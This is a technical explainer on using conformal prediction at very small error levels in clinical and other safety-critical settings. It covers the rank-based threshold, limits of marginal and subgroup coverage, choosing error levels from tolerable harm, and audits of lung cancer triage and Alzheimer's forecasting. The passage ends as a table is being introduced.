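# Conformal Prediction at Very Small Error Levels in Clinical and Other Safety-Critical Use

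## What conformal prediction guarantees and when an error level is very small

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a margin of error to a predictive model's output. Instead of a single answer, the user receives a prediction set, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a range for tomorrow's river level. The set contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses beforehand, such as 90% or 99.9%. That rate is called the coverage, and the share of cases in which the set does not contain the true answer is the miss rate. The method works with any model and assumes very little about the data. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it in the late 1990s, and it has become popular in statistics and machine learning in the past decade.

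Conformal prediction is commonly set to 90% coverage, with about 1,000 cases for calibration, but some users need far higher coverage. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the examples of flood protection and banks' financial reserves, where an outcome outside the prediction set can be a disaster and the law sometimes requires confidence close to 100%. Similarly, a hospital might need a tool that reads chest X-rays to miss at most 0.5% of patients with a dangerous condition. Suppose the hospital has 4,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses for calibration, 120 of whom have the condition. Whether that is enough depends on what the method guarantees, which follows from a short counting argument.

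### From a trained model to a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. It takes its name from a split in the data: one part trains the model, and the other part, the calibration set, stays out of training. (Full conformal prediction, the original version, needs no split but retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is rarely practical with a large neural network.)

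Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a trained model that gives each possible answer a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong. The user then chooses a score, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer. If a patient has pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.88, the true answer has a score of 0.12. The user computes the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes as the threshold the score at rank

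k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here α is the error level, the share of cases in which the prediction set may miss the true answer. The brackets mean rounding up. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.34, 0.46 and 0.71, and the user accepts errors in 10% of cases. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, and the threshold is the ninth score, 0.71. For a new X-ray, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.55, a normal lung 0.32 and a collapsed lung 0.13. The scores are 0.45, 0.68 and 0.87. Only the first two are below 0.71, so the prediction set is {pneumonia, normal lung}. The set excludes a collapsed lung, but the doctor still has to decide between the other two.

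### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. Its only assumption about the data is that the calibration cases and the new case, taken together, are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable if all its possible orderings have the same probability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

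The new patient's true answer also has a score, although the user does not know it. Together with the n calibration scores, this makes n + 1 scores. Every ordering of them is equally likely, so if no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is among the k lowest, and so at or below the threshold, is k/(n + 1). The prediction set contains the true answer in exactly these cases. Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), the coverage is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

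The quality of the model affects the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores are pure noise, each set is a random sample of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the new case, and leaving it out matters when there are few calibration cases. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares thresholds with and without this correction for a filter meant to catch 90% of the unsupported claims in scientific text. With 25 calibration cases, the uncorrected threshold caught 84.8%, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. The corrected threshold caught 92.2%, almost exactly the 24/26 that the rank rule predicts. With 200 cases, the two differed by only half a percentage point.

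The same counting argument also gives the average coverage when the threshold is the largest calibration score. A new score exceeds this threshold only if it ranks highest among all n + 1 scores, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. Average coverage is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 90% with nine calibration cases, 99% with 99 and 99.9% with 999.

If a user asks for coverage above n/(n + 1), the required rank k is larger than the number of scores. With nine scores and α = 0.05, for example, k = ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth score. The convention is then to make the threshold infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. This set is valid but uninformative.

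A more sophisticated rule does not help when α is smaller than 1/(n + 1). In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a new proof that any method achieving its coverage level for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction. If the method also ignores the order of the calibration cases, it excludes a candidate answer only when the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the candidate's own is α or less. The candidate's own score always counts towards that share, so the share is at least 1/(n + 1). When α is smaller than this, the method cannot exclude any answer. A finite threshold then needs a further assumption, for example about the shape of the distribution of high scores.

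### What the average leaves open

The probability in the guarantee covers the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, meaning that the guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, each with new calibration cases and a new patient. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that the probability strictly applies only to a predictor that has not yet been calibrated.

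A hospital calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of patients. That threshold's coverage can be above or below the target. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found that with ten calibration cases and a 90% target, 19% of calibrations gave less than 85% coverage.

The guarantee also does not hold for each patient. A patient might want to know the chance that her own prediction set contains the truth, given her X-ray. Tibshirani and colleagues show that no useful method can guarantee that this chance is at least 1 − α for every X-ray in every possible population. Since no two X-rays are alike, the calibration data contain no other case with the same image, and a method with this guarantee would have to allow for the image being an exception to every pattern in the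 data. Its sets for that patient would then have to contain, on average, at least a share 1 − α of all possible answers. Returning every possible answer with probability 1 − α, and no answer otherwise, would do as well. If the answer can be any number, the average length of the interval is infinite.

The guarantee also does not apply to each group of patients separately. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the prediction sets always contain the true answer for group A, which makes up 90% of people, and never for group B, the other 10%. Overall coverage is still 90%, as required.

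### When an error level is very small

Whether an error level α is very small depends on the number of calibration cases, n. For an α of 0.001, 100,000 cases are ample and 500 are too few. The relevant quantity is (n + 1)α, which is roughly the number of calibration cases expected beyond the correct threshold. Rounded down, it also gives the threshold's rank among the calibration scores, counting from the largest. If (n + 1)α is 20, the threshold is the 20th-largest score, and if it is 1, the threshold is the largest. Below 1, the average guarantee supports no finite threshold.

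Pasche and colleagues call an error level α "extreme" only when it is below 1/(n + 1), so that (n + 1)α is less than 1. They add that the threshold can vary enormously from one calibration set to the next even when α is slightly above that limit. It therefore makes sense to call an error level very small whenever (n + 1)α is no more than a handful. When it is a handful, a few unusual patients determine the threshold, and one wrong diagnosis among them can move it. Users reach very small error levels sooner than they might expect, because the calibration cases cannot also be used to train the model and are often few.

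For the X-ray tool, using all 4,000 patients gives (n + 1)α = 4,001 × 0.005, or about 20. But the requirement concerns patients who have the condition. There are 120 of them, so (n + 1)α is 121 × 0.005, or about 0.6. Because this is less than 1, the only valid set is the unbounded one. A threshold at the largest of the 120 scores would miss 1 in 121 such patients on average, or 0.83%, which is more than the 0.5% allowed.

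Differences like this are easy to overlook in coverage figures, since 99.2% and 99.5% look much the same. They are easier to see in the error ratio, which is the actual miss rate divided by α. A ratio of 2 means twice the permitted errors. For the X-ray tool with its threshold at the largest score, the ratio averages about 1.7. The table shows how much a one-percentage-point shortfall in coverage matters at different error levels.

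| Error level α | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Permitted misses per 10,000 cases | Actual misses per 10,000 cases | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 89% | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 94% | 500 | 600 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 10 | 110 | 11 |

Few users would notice a coverage shortfall of one percentage point at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.001 it means eleven times as many misses as the user agreed to. A test that accepts any coverage within one percentage point of the target is therefore useless at α = 0.001, although it is sensible at α = 0.1.

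Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, ran a cancer detector on prostate biopsies at a confidence level of 99.9%, or α = 0.001. They calibrated it separately on 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, so (n + 1)α was 0.47 for the benign class and 0.37 for cancer. Both values are below 1, so by the rank rule every prediction set should have contained both labels. But 618 of the 794 sets in the main test (78%) contained only the correct label.

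The likely reason is that the calculation left out the "+ 1" that counts the new case. Olsson and colleagues describe judging each label by the proportion of calibration cases with more extreme scores, and they do not mention including the new case. Without it, the proportion can be zero, and a label is excluded whenever its score exceeds the largest calibration score for its class. If the software worked this way, the n/(n + 1) law gives an average miss rate for cancers of 1/367, or 0.27%, and an error ratio of 2.7. The detector missed one cancer out of 354, which fits this calculation well but would not be very surprising at a true rate of 0.1% either.

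### Two ways to fail

A system at a very small error level can fail by leaving the true answer out of its prediction sets more often than that level allows. This happens when the threshold is too low because of an unlucky calibration, a formula used without its correction, or a change in the patients. The sets look precise, and a doctor cannot tell from them that the true answer is missing too often. The error ratio measures this failure, but only on cases where somebody later establishes the true answer.

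The other failure, sets that are too large to use, is easy to see. An X-ray tool that returns {condition present, condition absent} for every patient never misses anyone and meets the 0.5% requirement, but it does not reduce the radiologist's work. A report of perfect coverage may describe such a tool, so coverage means little without the size of the sets. Raising the threshold reduces misses but makes the sets larger. With too few calibration cases, there may be no threshold that avoids both failures. Pasche and colleagues found both in their flood forecasts, where the classical method gave either uninformative intervals or too little coverage.

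Both can also occur together. Olsson and colleagues tested their detector on 179 biopsies chosen for rare and confusing tissue, so the average guarantee did not apply. The prediction sets contained both labels for 143 biopsies (80%) and omitted the correct label for three, about 17 times the permitted rate.

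## Turning a safety requirement into an error level

The rule for setting the threshold takes α as given. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025), which proposes varying α from case to case, says standard conformal methods offer "no principled way to choose" it. The choice depends on how much harm is tolerable, which the calibration scores do not measure.

### From tolerable harm to α

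Suppose the hospital with the X-ray tool takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, one per patient, and 600 of those patients (3%) have the dangerous condition. The share is the same among its 4,000 calibration patients. For each X-ray, the tool returns a set containing "present", "absent", both or neither. If the set is {absent}, the X-ray goes to the back of the queue and a radiologist may not see it for days. Otherwise, a radiologist reads it within the hour.

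The harmful event is therefore that a patient with the condition gets the set {absent}. An empty set also lacks the true answer, so it counts as a miss in the theory, but here it leads to a prompt reading and does no harm. It might do harm under a different rule for empty sets.

The requirement must also specify which cases the error level covers. With 20,000 cases a year, an error level α of 0.01 permits 200 misses a year, and 0.001 permits 20. These numbers are much smaller if α applies only to patients with the condition.

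| Error level α | Permitted misses a year if α applies to all 20,000 X-rays | Permitted misses a year if α applies to the 600 patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.6 |

The hospital allows the tool to miss at most 0.5% of patients with the condition, or three a year. If an engineer sets α = 0.005 for all X-rays together, the average guarantee permits 100 misses a year, and all of them could be among the 600 patients with the condition. The tool would then miss one in six of these patients, about 33 times the limit, even though its overall coverage was on target.

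A hospital that starts from a tolerable number of harmful events can calculate

α = H / (N × h).

The error level is α = H/(Nh), where H is the tolerable number of harmful events a year, N is the number of patients a year who could suffer one, and h is the probability that a miss leads to harm. With H = 3, N = 600 and h = 1, α is 0.005.

H is an average, so even if the tool misses patients at a rate of exactly 0.5%, about one year in twelve will have six or more misses. A hospital that wants at most three misses a year in 95% of years needs an average of about 1.4 a year, which means an α of about 0.0023.

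A limit on misses per year allows a larger α when fewer patients have the condition. If the hospital used the tool for screening, where perhaps 0.3% of people have the condition, N would fall to 60 and three misses a year would allow an α of 0.05. Each person with the condition would then be ten times as likely to be missed. A limit per patient with the condition, like the 0.5% here, prevents this.

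### How safety engineers state tolerable failure rates

Safety engineers have long derived failure rates from the amount of harm that is tolerable. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. In the publisher's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022), engineers start with the tolerable risk, meaning the risk that society accepts in a given context. They use it to determine how reliable the protection must be, and then build the system. The overview's examples of such systems include medical devices and decision-support tools whose errors affect safety.

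In IEC's worked example, a machine without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers this to about once in 800 years. To achieve that reduction, the function can fail at most about once in every 80 times it is needed. IEC's standard has four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers risk reductions by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and each further level raises both limits tenfold, up to 100,000 at level 4.

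On this scale, missing one in 200 patients with the condition is a risk reduction factor of 200, which is level 2. An α of 0.1 gives a factor of 10, just short of level 1. This compares only the numbers, but the standard also regulates how engineers design, test and maintain a system.

According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the standard uses two denominators. Engineers state the probability of failure per demand for a system that has to act no more than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often. The X-ray tool has 600 demands a year, one for each patient with the condition. Missing three of those patients a year is a failure rate of 0.005 per demand, which looks respectable. The same misses come to about 0.0003 per hour, which looks poor because it is over 30 times the lowest rate that HSE lets anyone claim for a control system not built for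 safety.

HSE also gives failure rates for people acting as a safeguard, which are relevant to h. In a well-designed plant, engineers typically assume that an operator fails to act correctly once in 10 demands, and with exceptional care perhaps once in 100. If a second reader caught nine in ten of the tool's misses before any harm, h would be 0.1 and α could rise to 0.05. But HSE's figures are for operators responding to alarms, and no alarm sounds when the tool wrongly marks a patient {absent}. HSE also asks for safeguards that are independent of one another, and a reader who has seen the tool's answer is not independent of it. The hospital should therefore keep h at 1 unless it has measured how many missed patients its staff catch in time.

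For medical devices, including software, the corresponding standard is ISO 14971. According to ISO's summary (2019), the standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels or cover decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. A hospital therefore cannot look up its α in the standard.

*Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* (Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich, 2026) applies the standard to chest X-rays. It defines risk as likelihood times severity, and notes that risk managers often grade both by factors of ten, such as 1% and 0.1%. If missing one disease does ten times as much harm as missing another, it should therefore happen a tenth as often.

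The likelihood of a missed case is the prevalence of the disease multiplied by the share of sick patients that the tool misses. For the hospital this is 0.03 × 0.005 = 0.00015, or three in 20,000. The prevalence must be the hospital's own, because developers often use test data with a much higher share of sick patients. In the X-ray collection that Wiggerthale and colleagues used, 64% of the test images showed pneumonia or tuberculosis.

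### Why α = 0.1 is customary

Researchers usually set α to 0.1 out of habit. Kladny and colleagues use this value as an example to explain the guarantee, as do Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. Neither paper bases the value on an analysis of harm.

Setting α = 0.1 is convenient for comparing methods, but that convenience is unrelated to how many patients a hospital may miss. With 500 calibration cases, (n + 1)α is about 50, which keeps the threshold stable, and misses are common enough to count in a modest test set. At α = 0.001, researchers would need about 50,000 calibration cases for the same stability.

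The same is true of medical machine learning more broadly. In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, Haimerl and Reich (2025) examined 30 papers from the year to November 2022 on sorting medical cases into two classes. Most reported standard measures such as accuracy, without weighing a missed disease against a false alarm.

Researchers can also choose α from the data. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) identifies the level that comes closest to the ideal balance between small prediction sets and few errors, but notes that this level is not the best for every application, because the consequences of a miss, a review and an escalation differ. It could serve as a starting point where misses do little harm. Where a miss can be fatal, α must first meet the safety requirement, even if that means a smaller α and therefore larger sets.

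### Errors among one-answer sets

Even a well-chosen α limits only the share of all sets that lack the true answer. Users mostly act on sets with a single answer, and these can be wrong far more often.

Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of two tools with 90% coverage, each choosing between two possible answers. The first gives a correct single answer in 80% of cases, a wrong one in 10% and both answers in 10%, so one in nine of its single answers is wrong. The second gives both answers in 90% of cases and a wrong single answer in the other 10%, so all of its single answers are wrong.

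Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the general rule for two possible answers. A set with both answers is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the one-answer sets must account for all remaining errors:

error rate among one-answer sets = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of one-answer sets).

Even when the overall miss rate is exactly α, the error rate among single answers can be higher or lower than α. Suppose α is 0.005, no sets are empty, 10% of sets contain one answer, and all the misses are in those sets. Then 5% of the single answers are wrong, ten times the error level. Empty sets lower the error rate among single answers because every empty set counts as a miss. Suppose α is 0.1, 6% of sets are empty, and the other 94% contain one answer. Then only about 4% of the single answers are wrong.

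A hospital can estimate this rate from new X-rays without knowing the diagnoses, because it only has to count the sets of each size. But the estimate assumes that the overall miss rate is on target, so it cannot reveal a bad threshold. It also averages over the two answers, which may differ greatly in reliability.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) separates the two answers in a table of set type against true label. The table below shows its results for one toxicity test from Tox21, a public collection of chemical data, converted to counts per 1,000 chemicals. Zwart calibrated toxic and non-toxic chemicals separately at α = 0.1, with a small-sample correction, and counted the results on separate data.

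| Prediction set | Truly non-toxic | Truly toxic | Total | Share of sets without the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {non-toxic} | 581 | 11 | 592 | 1.9% |
| {toxic} | 70 | 106 | 176 | 39.8% |
| Both labels | 201 | 31 | 232 | 0% |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 852 | 148 | 1,000 | 8.1% |

Coverage is the sum of the cells in which the set contains the true label: 581 + 106 + 201 + 31 = 919, or 91.9%. It is similar for non-toxic chemicals (91.8%) and toxic ones (92.6%). Yet 40% of the chemicals labelled {toxic} are non-toxic, while 2% of those labelled {non-toxic} are toxic. This is because non-toxic chemicals are almost six times as common, so a similar miss rate produces many more wrong labels among them.

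Zwart points out that the best action for each type of set depends on the mix of true labels within it and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to run a further test on the 592 chemicals labelled {non-toxic}. It can't decide this from coverage alone. Testing them all would catch 11 toxic chemicals and involve 581 unnecessary tests, which is worthwhile if missing a toxic chemical is more than about 50 times as bad as running an unnecessary test.

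With more than two possible answers, a set of several answers can also be wrong, and the simple formula no longer applies. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open language models, Qwen and Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions with four to six options each. The 24 settings combined the two models, the two languages, three error levels, and probabilities with and without a correction for overconfidence. In every setting, average coverage over 100 random splits of the data was within 0.006 of the target.

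The one-answer sets were much less reliable. Mariya examined them for Qwen at a target of 90%:

| Questions | Probabilities | Coverage of all sets | Share of sets with one answer | One-answer sets that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Uncorrected | 90.5% | 30.3% | 83.8% |
| English | Corrected | 90.5% | 23.4% | 86.7% |
| Arabic | Uncorrected | 90.2% | 13.0% | 70.8% |
| Arabic | Corrected | 90.1% | 4.9% | 78.1% |

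A user who relied on the single answers would have been wrong in 13% to 29% of cases, up to about three times the 10% error level. Much of the gap comes from sets that contained every option. These made up 25% to 52% of all sets and always included the right answer, so the other sets could be wrong more than 10% of the time without pushing the overall error rate above 10%. Overconfidence also contributed. Before the correction, Qwen gave its answer a probability above 0.99 on 55% of the Arabic questions, but only 52% of those answers were right.

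These were exam questions, and Qwen answered only 56% of the English and 43% of the Arabic ones correctly, so the figures do not apply to a good clinical tool. The two sets of questions also differ in subject and difficulty, so the gap between the English and Arabic results may have nothing to do with language. But the study shows that coverage can be almost perfect even when single answers are unreliable.

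One-answer sets can also be right more often than the target, as Mehrtens and colleagues found in images of seven skin conditions. They attribute this to the neural network, which tends to be more accurate when it is more certain, and stress that conformal prediction does not guarantee the higher accuracy. For users who need to limit errors among accepted answers, they recommend selective classification, which accepts only answers above a confidence cut-off chosen so that the accepted answers reach a required accuracy with high probability.

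The X-ray requirement avoids part of the problem because it limits misses among patients with the condition. If at most 0.5% of these patients get a set that lacks "present", at most 0.5% can get the set {absent}. But a doctor who sees {absent} wants to know what share of patients with that result have the condition, and the requirement does not limit this share.

A tool could ignore the X-rays, return {absent} for a random 0.5% of patients and both answers for everyone else, and still meet the requirement on average. Each year it would send 100 patients to the back of the queue, and about three of them would have the condition, the same 3% rate as among all patients. A tool that also missed three patients but returned {absent} for 8,000 would be wrong in only 0.04% of its {absent} results. The hospital therefore needs a second limit, on the share of {absent} results that are wrong. If that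 limit is one in 1,000, a tool that misses three patients a year must return {absent} for at least 3,000.

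## Deciding which patients and outcomes the guarantee must cover

With an error level of 0.005 across all X-rays, the tool could still miss one in six patients with the dangerous condition. The same can happen to any other group, such as older patients, patients from one ward or patients with a rare disease. The hospital therefore has to decide which groups need their own guarantee, and each of those groups needs its own calibration cases.

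### How far a group can fall below the average

Suppose a group makes up a share π of all cases. The tool misses a share g of the group and a share r of everyone else, so its overall miss rate is

πg + (1 − π)r.

The average guarantee keeps this sum at or below α. Since r cannot be negative, πg alone is at most α, and therefore

g ≤ α/π.

The table gives the highest miss rate that a group can have while the average guarantee holds. This limit is α/π, where α is the average miss rate the guarantee allows and π is the group's share of the patients it covers. A group reaches the limit when the tool misses nobody outside the group. For the X-ray tool, the limit is 0.005/0.03, or 16.7%.

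| Group's share of cases | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.005 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 3% | 100% | 33% | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

If a group makes up a share π of cases, its error ratio can be as high as 1/π, which is about 33 for a group that makes up 3% of cases. At α = 0.1 the ratio cannot exceed 10, because at 10 the tool already misses every case in the group. Smaller error levels allow larger ratios, even though the miss rates themselves are lower.

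These are worst cases. Mehrtens and colleagues give a milder example from dermatology, in which 95% of patients are white and have 92% coverage, while 5% are Black and have 62%. Overall coverage is 90.5%, which meets a 90% target, but the error rate for Black patients is 38%, almost four times the permitted 10%. In their own test on seven skin conditions, overall coverage was on target, but ordinary moles had more coverage than required and the other six conditions, including melanoma, had less, which is the reverse of what a clinic would want. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, where several clinically important groups had lower coverage than the population as a whole.

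The bound can also be used to choose the error level. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, show that a method run at an error level of απ has a miss rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share π of cases. For the X-ray tool, this means calibrating on all patients together at an error level of 0.005 × 0.03 = 0.00015. But this doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. With 4,000 calibration patients, (n + 1) times the error level is about 0.6, the same as for the 120 sick patients on their own, so the only valid set is again the unbounded one.

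### A lung cancer audit close to the worst case

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a triage rule much like the hospital's, where the event was death within two years of a lung cancer scan. The rule released a patient without human review if the prediction set contained only "no event". Every other set, including an empty one, led to a review.

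One model used clinical data and the other used measurements from the scans. Both were developed on a collection of 420 patients, 60% of whom died within two years. Li and colleagues applied them to 123 patients from another collection, of whom 28 (23%) died. They used 31 of these patients to adjust the predicted risks to the lower death rate, another 31 to calibrate at α = 0.1, and the remaining 61 for testing. They repeated this for 200 random splits of the 123 patients.

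| Model | Threshold | Patients sent to review | Share of those who died whom the rule released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | One for all, risks unadjusted | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical | One for all, risks adjusted | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical | Separate for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Scan-based | One for all, risks unadjusted | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Scan-based | One for all, risks adjusted | 47.8% | 41.0% |
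| Scan-based | Separate for each outcome | 98.0% | 1.9% |

For the clinical model, the adjustment more than halved the review work and barely changed overall coverage, which fell from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the rule now released 39% of the patients who went on to die, and at this death rate of 23%, the bound allows it to release up to 44% of them. Someone who looked only at workload and coverage would not have seen this and would have approved the change. The released patients who died made up about 9% of all patients (39% of 23%), which is also the overall miss rate, so almost all the misses were patients who died.

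Li and colleagues explain that survivors, who were 77% of the population, determined the shared threshold. A threshold that covers all survivors needs only another 13 percentage points to reach 90% coverage, so it can leave out 10 of the 23 points that belong to patients who died. With or without risk adjustment, the scan-based model released about 41% of the patients who died, so the adjustment was not needed for this failure to occur.

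The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 28 deaths and all 200 divisions reused the same patients. In one in twenty divisions, the adjusted clinical model released at least 77% of the patients who died. Li and colleagues also excluded 88 of the original 211 patients because of missing data or short follow-up. They present the work as a study of the mechanism, not clinical validation.

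### Separate thresholds and their price

The usual remedy is group-wise calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each group. If staff can identify the group beforehand, as with age or sex, the tool uses only the calibration scores from the new patient's group. The counting argument then applies within that group, so the guarantee holds for that group on average.

Groups defined by the diagnosis need a different procedure, because the new patient's diagnosis is still unknown. The tool compares each candidate answer with the calibration patients for whom that answer was true. The set includes "present" if its score is no higher than the threshold from sick patients, and "absent" if its score is no higher than the threshold from healthy ones. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes how this gives valid coverage for each outcome. Li and colleagues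 point out the further advantage that raising or lowering all predicted risks without changing their order doesn't affect the sets, because the ranks within each outcome stay the same.

The error levels can differ too. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) uses α = 0.01 for dangerous findings, such as a misplaced breathing tube, and 0.1 for everything else. The hospital could use 0.005 for "present" and 0.1 for "absent". Up to 10% of healthy patients would then get a set without "absent", and the only consequence would be a prompt reading.

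Group-wise calibration requires more data. At α = 0.01, a finite threshold needs at least 99 calibration cases from the group. If 2% of patients have the condition, a hospital needs data from about 4,950 patients to expect 99 cases. A sample of that size contains enough cases only about half the time, and the hospital needs about 5,600 patients to be 90% sure of having enough. For the X-ray tool, with α = 0.005 and 3% of patients affected, the minimum is 199 sick patients, or about 6,630 patients in all, but the hospital has only 120 sick patients among 4,000.

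The same problem occurred in the lung cancer audit at a much larger error level. At α = 0.1, the rule needed at least nine deaths for calibration, but the 31 calibration patients included only seven on average. In 77% of the data splits there were too few deaths, so every prediction set included "event" and the rule released no one from review. This is why separate thresholds sent over 95% of patients to review.

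More calibration patients helped only partly. With 61, the chance of having too few deaths fell to 1%, but the clinical model still sent 85% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died, probably because the model was weak. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died only 69% of the time. With separate thresholds, a weak model's errors show up as extra reviews, but the model doesn't get better at telling patients apart.

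Dividing the groups further leaves fewer patients to calibrate each one. If the hospital wanted a guarantee for men and women in three age bands, its 120 sick patients would be split into six groups of about 20. Mehrtens and colleagues note that rare diseases and combinations of attributes can make separate calibration impractical. They also ask whether a hospital with enough labelled data for separate calibration should use it to improve the model instead.

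*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) concludes that no procedure can bound the coverage for an outcome with no calibration cases. It proposes predicting a suitable threshold from known features of the outcome. In a test on everyday photographs, this method achieved 42% of the possible improvement. The predicted threshold may be a sensible guess for a rare disease, but it does not guarantee coverage. A bound is still possible for a set of similar diseases taken together.

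### Rare groups and sicker patients in Alzheimer's forecasts

A group can have poor coverage because it contributes few calibration cases or because its members are harder to predict. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, separate these causes in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They used two research cohorts, ADNI with 400 people and OASIS-3 with 658. Their models used data from a single visit to predict brain and memory measurements 12, 24 and 48 months later. A prediction counted as correct only if every measurement at the later visit (up to 26 in ADNI and seven in OASIS-3) was within its interval.

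Zhong and colleagues tested two very different forecasting models: a latent ODE, which represents the disease as a continuous hidden process, and a normalizing flow, which learns the joint distribution of all the measurements. The audit covered nine attributes: two genetic ones, sex, age, education, race, diagnosis and two measures of severity. For every attribute except sex, the researchers decided which group was at highest risk before looking at the coverage. For sex, which has no obvious direction of risk, they chose men. OASIS-3 has no separate diagnosis attribute, so there were 17 groups. Testing each group with both models at error levels of 0.1 and 0.05 gave 68 combinations.

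In 57 of the 68 combinations, coverage of the high-risk group was more than one percentage point below target, although overall coverage was on target. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 to using a single threshold for everyone, but its detailed results do not support this. A single threshold fell short for 44% of the high-risk groups and separate thresholds for 71%, so the 57 probably counts combinations in which at least one method fell short. With a single threshold, coverage of groups at high clinical or genetic risk averaged 6.1 percentage points below target. Coverage of demographic groups was on target on average, but it was about five points short for people aged 80 or over and up to nine points short for people with little education.

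The high failure rate of separate thresholds came mainly from rarity. Each split of the ADNI data left about 73 people for calibration, so the typical group had only about 17 calibration visits at each forecast horizon. Where the rank rule called for an infinite threshold, Zhong and colleagues used the largest score instead, to keep the intervals usable. The n/(n + 1) law then limits average coverage to 17/18, or 94.4%, which is enough at α = 0.1 but not at 0.05. At α = 0.005, the same 17 visits would give an average error rate about 11 times α, so the effect of rarity gets worse as α shrinks. In one analysis of 1,346 small groups, the average difference between measured coverage and the law's value was 0.2 percentage points.

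A single threshold avoids this problem because it uses everyone's scores, but it covers too few of the sicker patients when their errors are larger. In that case their scores have a heavy tail, meaning that more of them are very high. A threshold that covers 90% of all patients may then cover only 80% of the sicker ones. More calibration data would make the estimate of the shared threshold more precise, but would not bring it closer to the one the sicker patients need. Among the larger groups in the audit, coverage fell as the group's own threshold rose relative to the shared one (a correlation of −0.83).

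Zhong and colleagues write that this second problem is worse at α = 0.1 than at 0.05. That may be true in percentage points, but the error ratio can move the other way. Suppose 3% of patients have scores that are twice as large on average as everyone else's, and the scores in both groups follow an exponential distribution. With a single threshold and unlimited calibration data, the results would be:

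| Error level α | Miss rate in the sicker group | Shortfall in percentage points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 20.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 8.7% | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.005 | 5.8% | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| 0.001 | 2.0% | 1.9 | 20.2 |

The shortfall in percentage points almost disappears while the error ratio rises more than sixfold, so a hospital that tracked only the shortfall would wrongly think the problem was going away.

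The most severely affected group in ADNI, with scores above 4 on the CDR-SB dementia scale, illustrates both measures. The table shows this group's coverage under the normalizing flow with different ways of setting the threshold.

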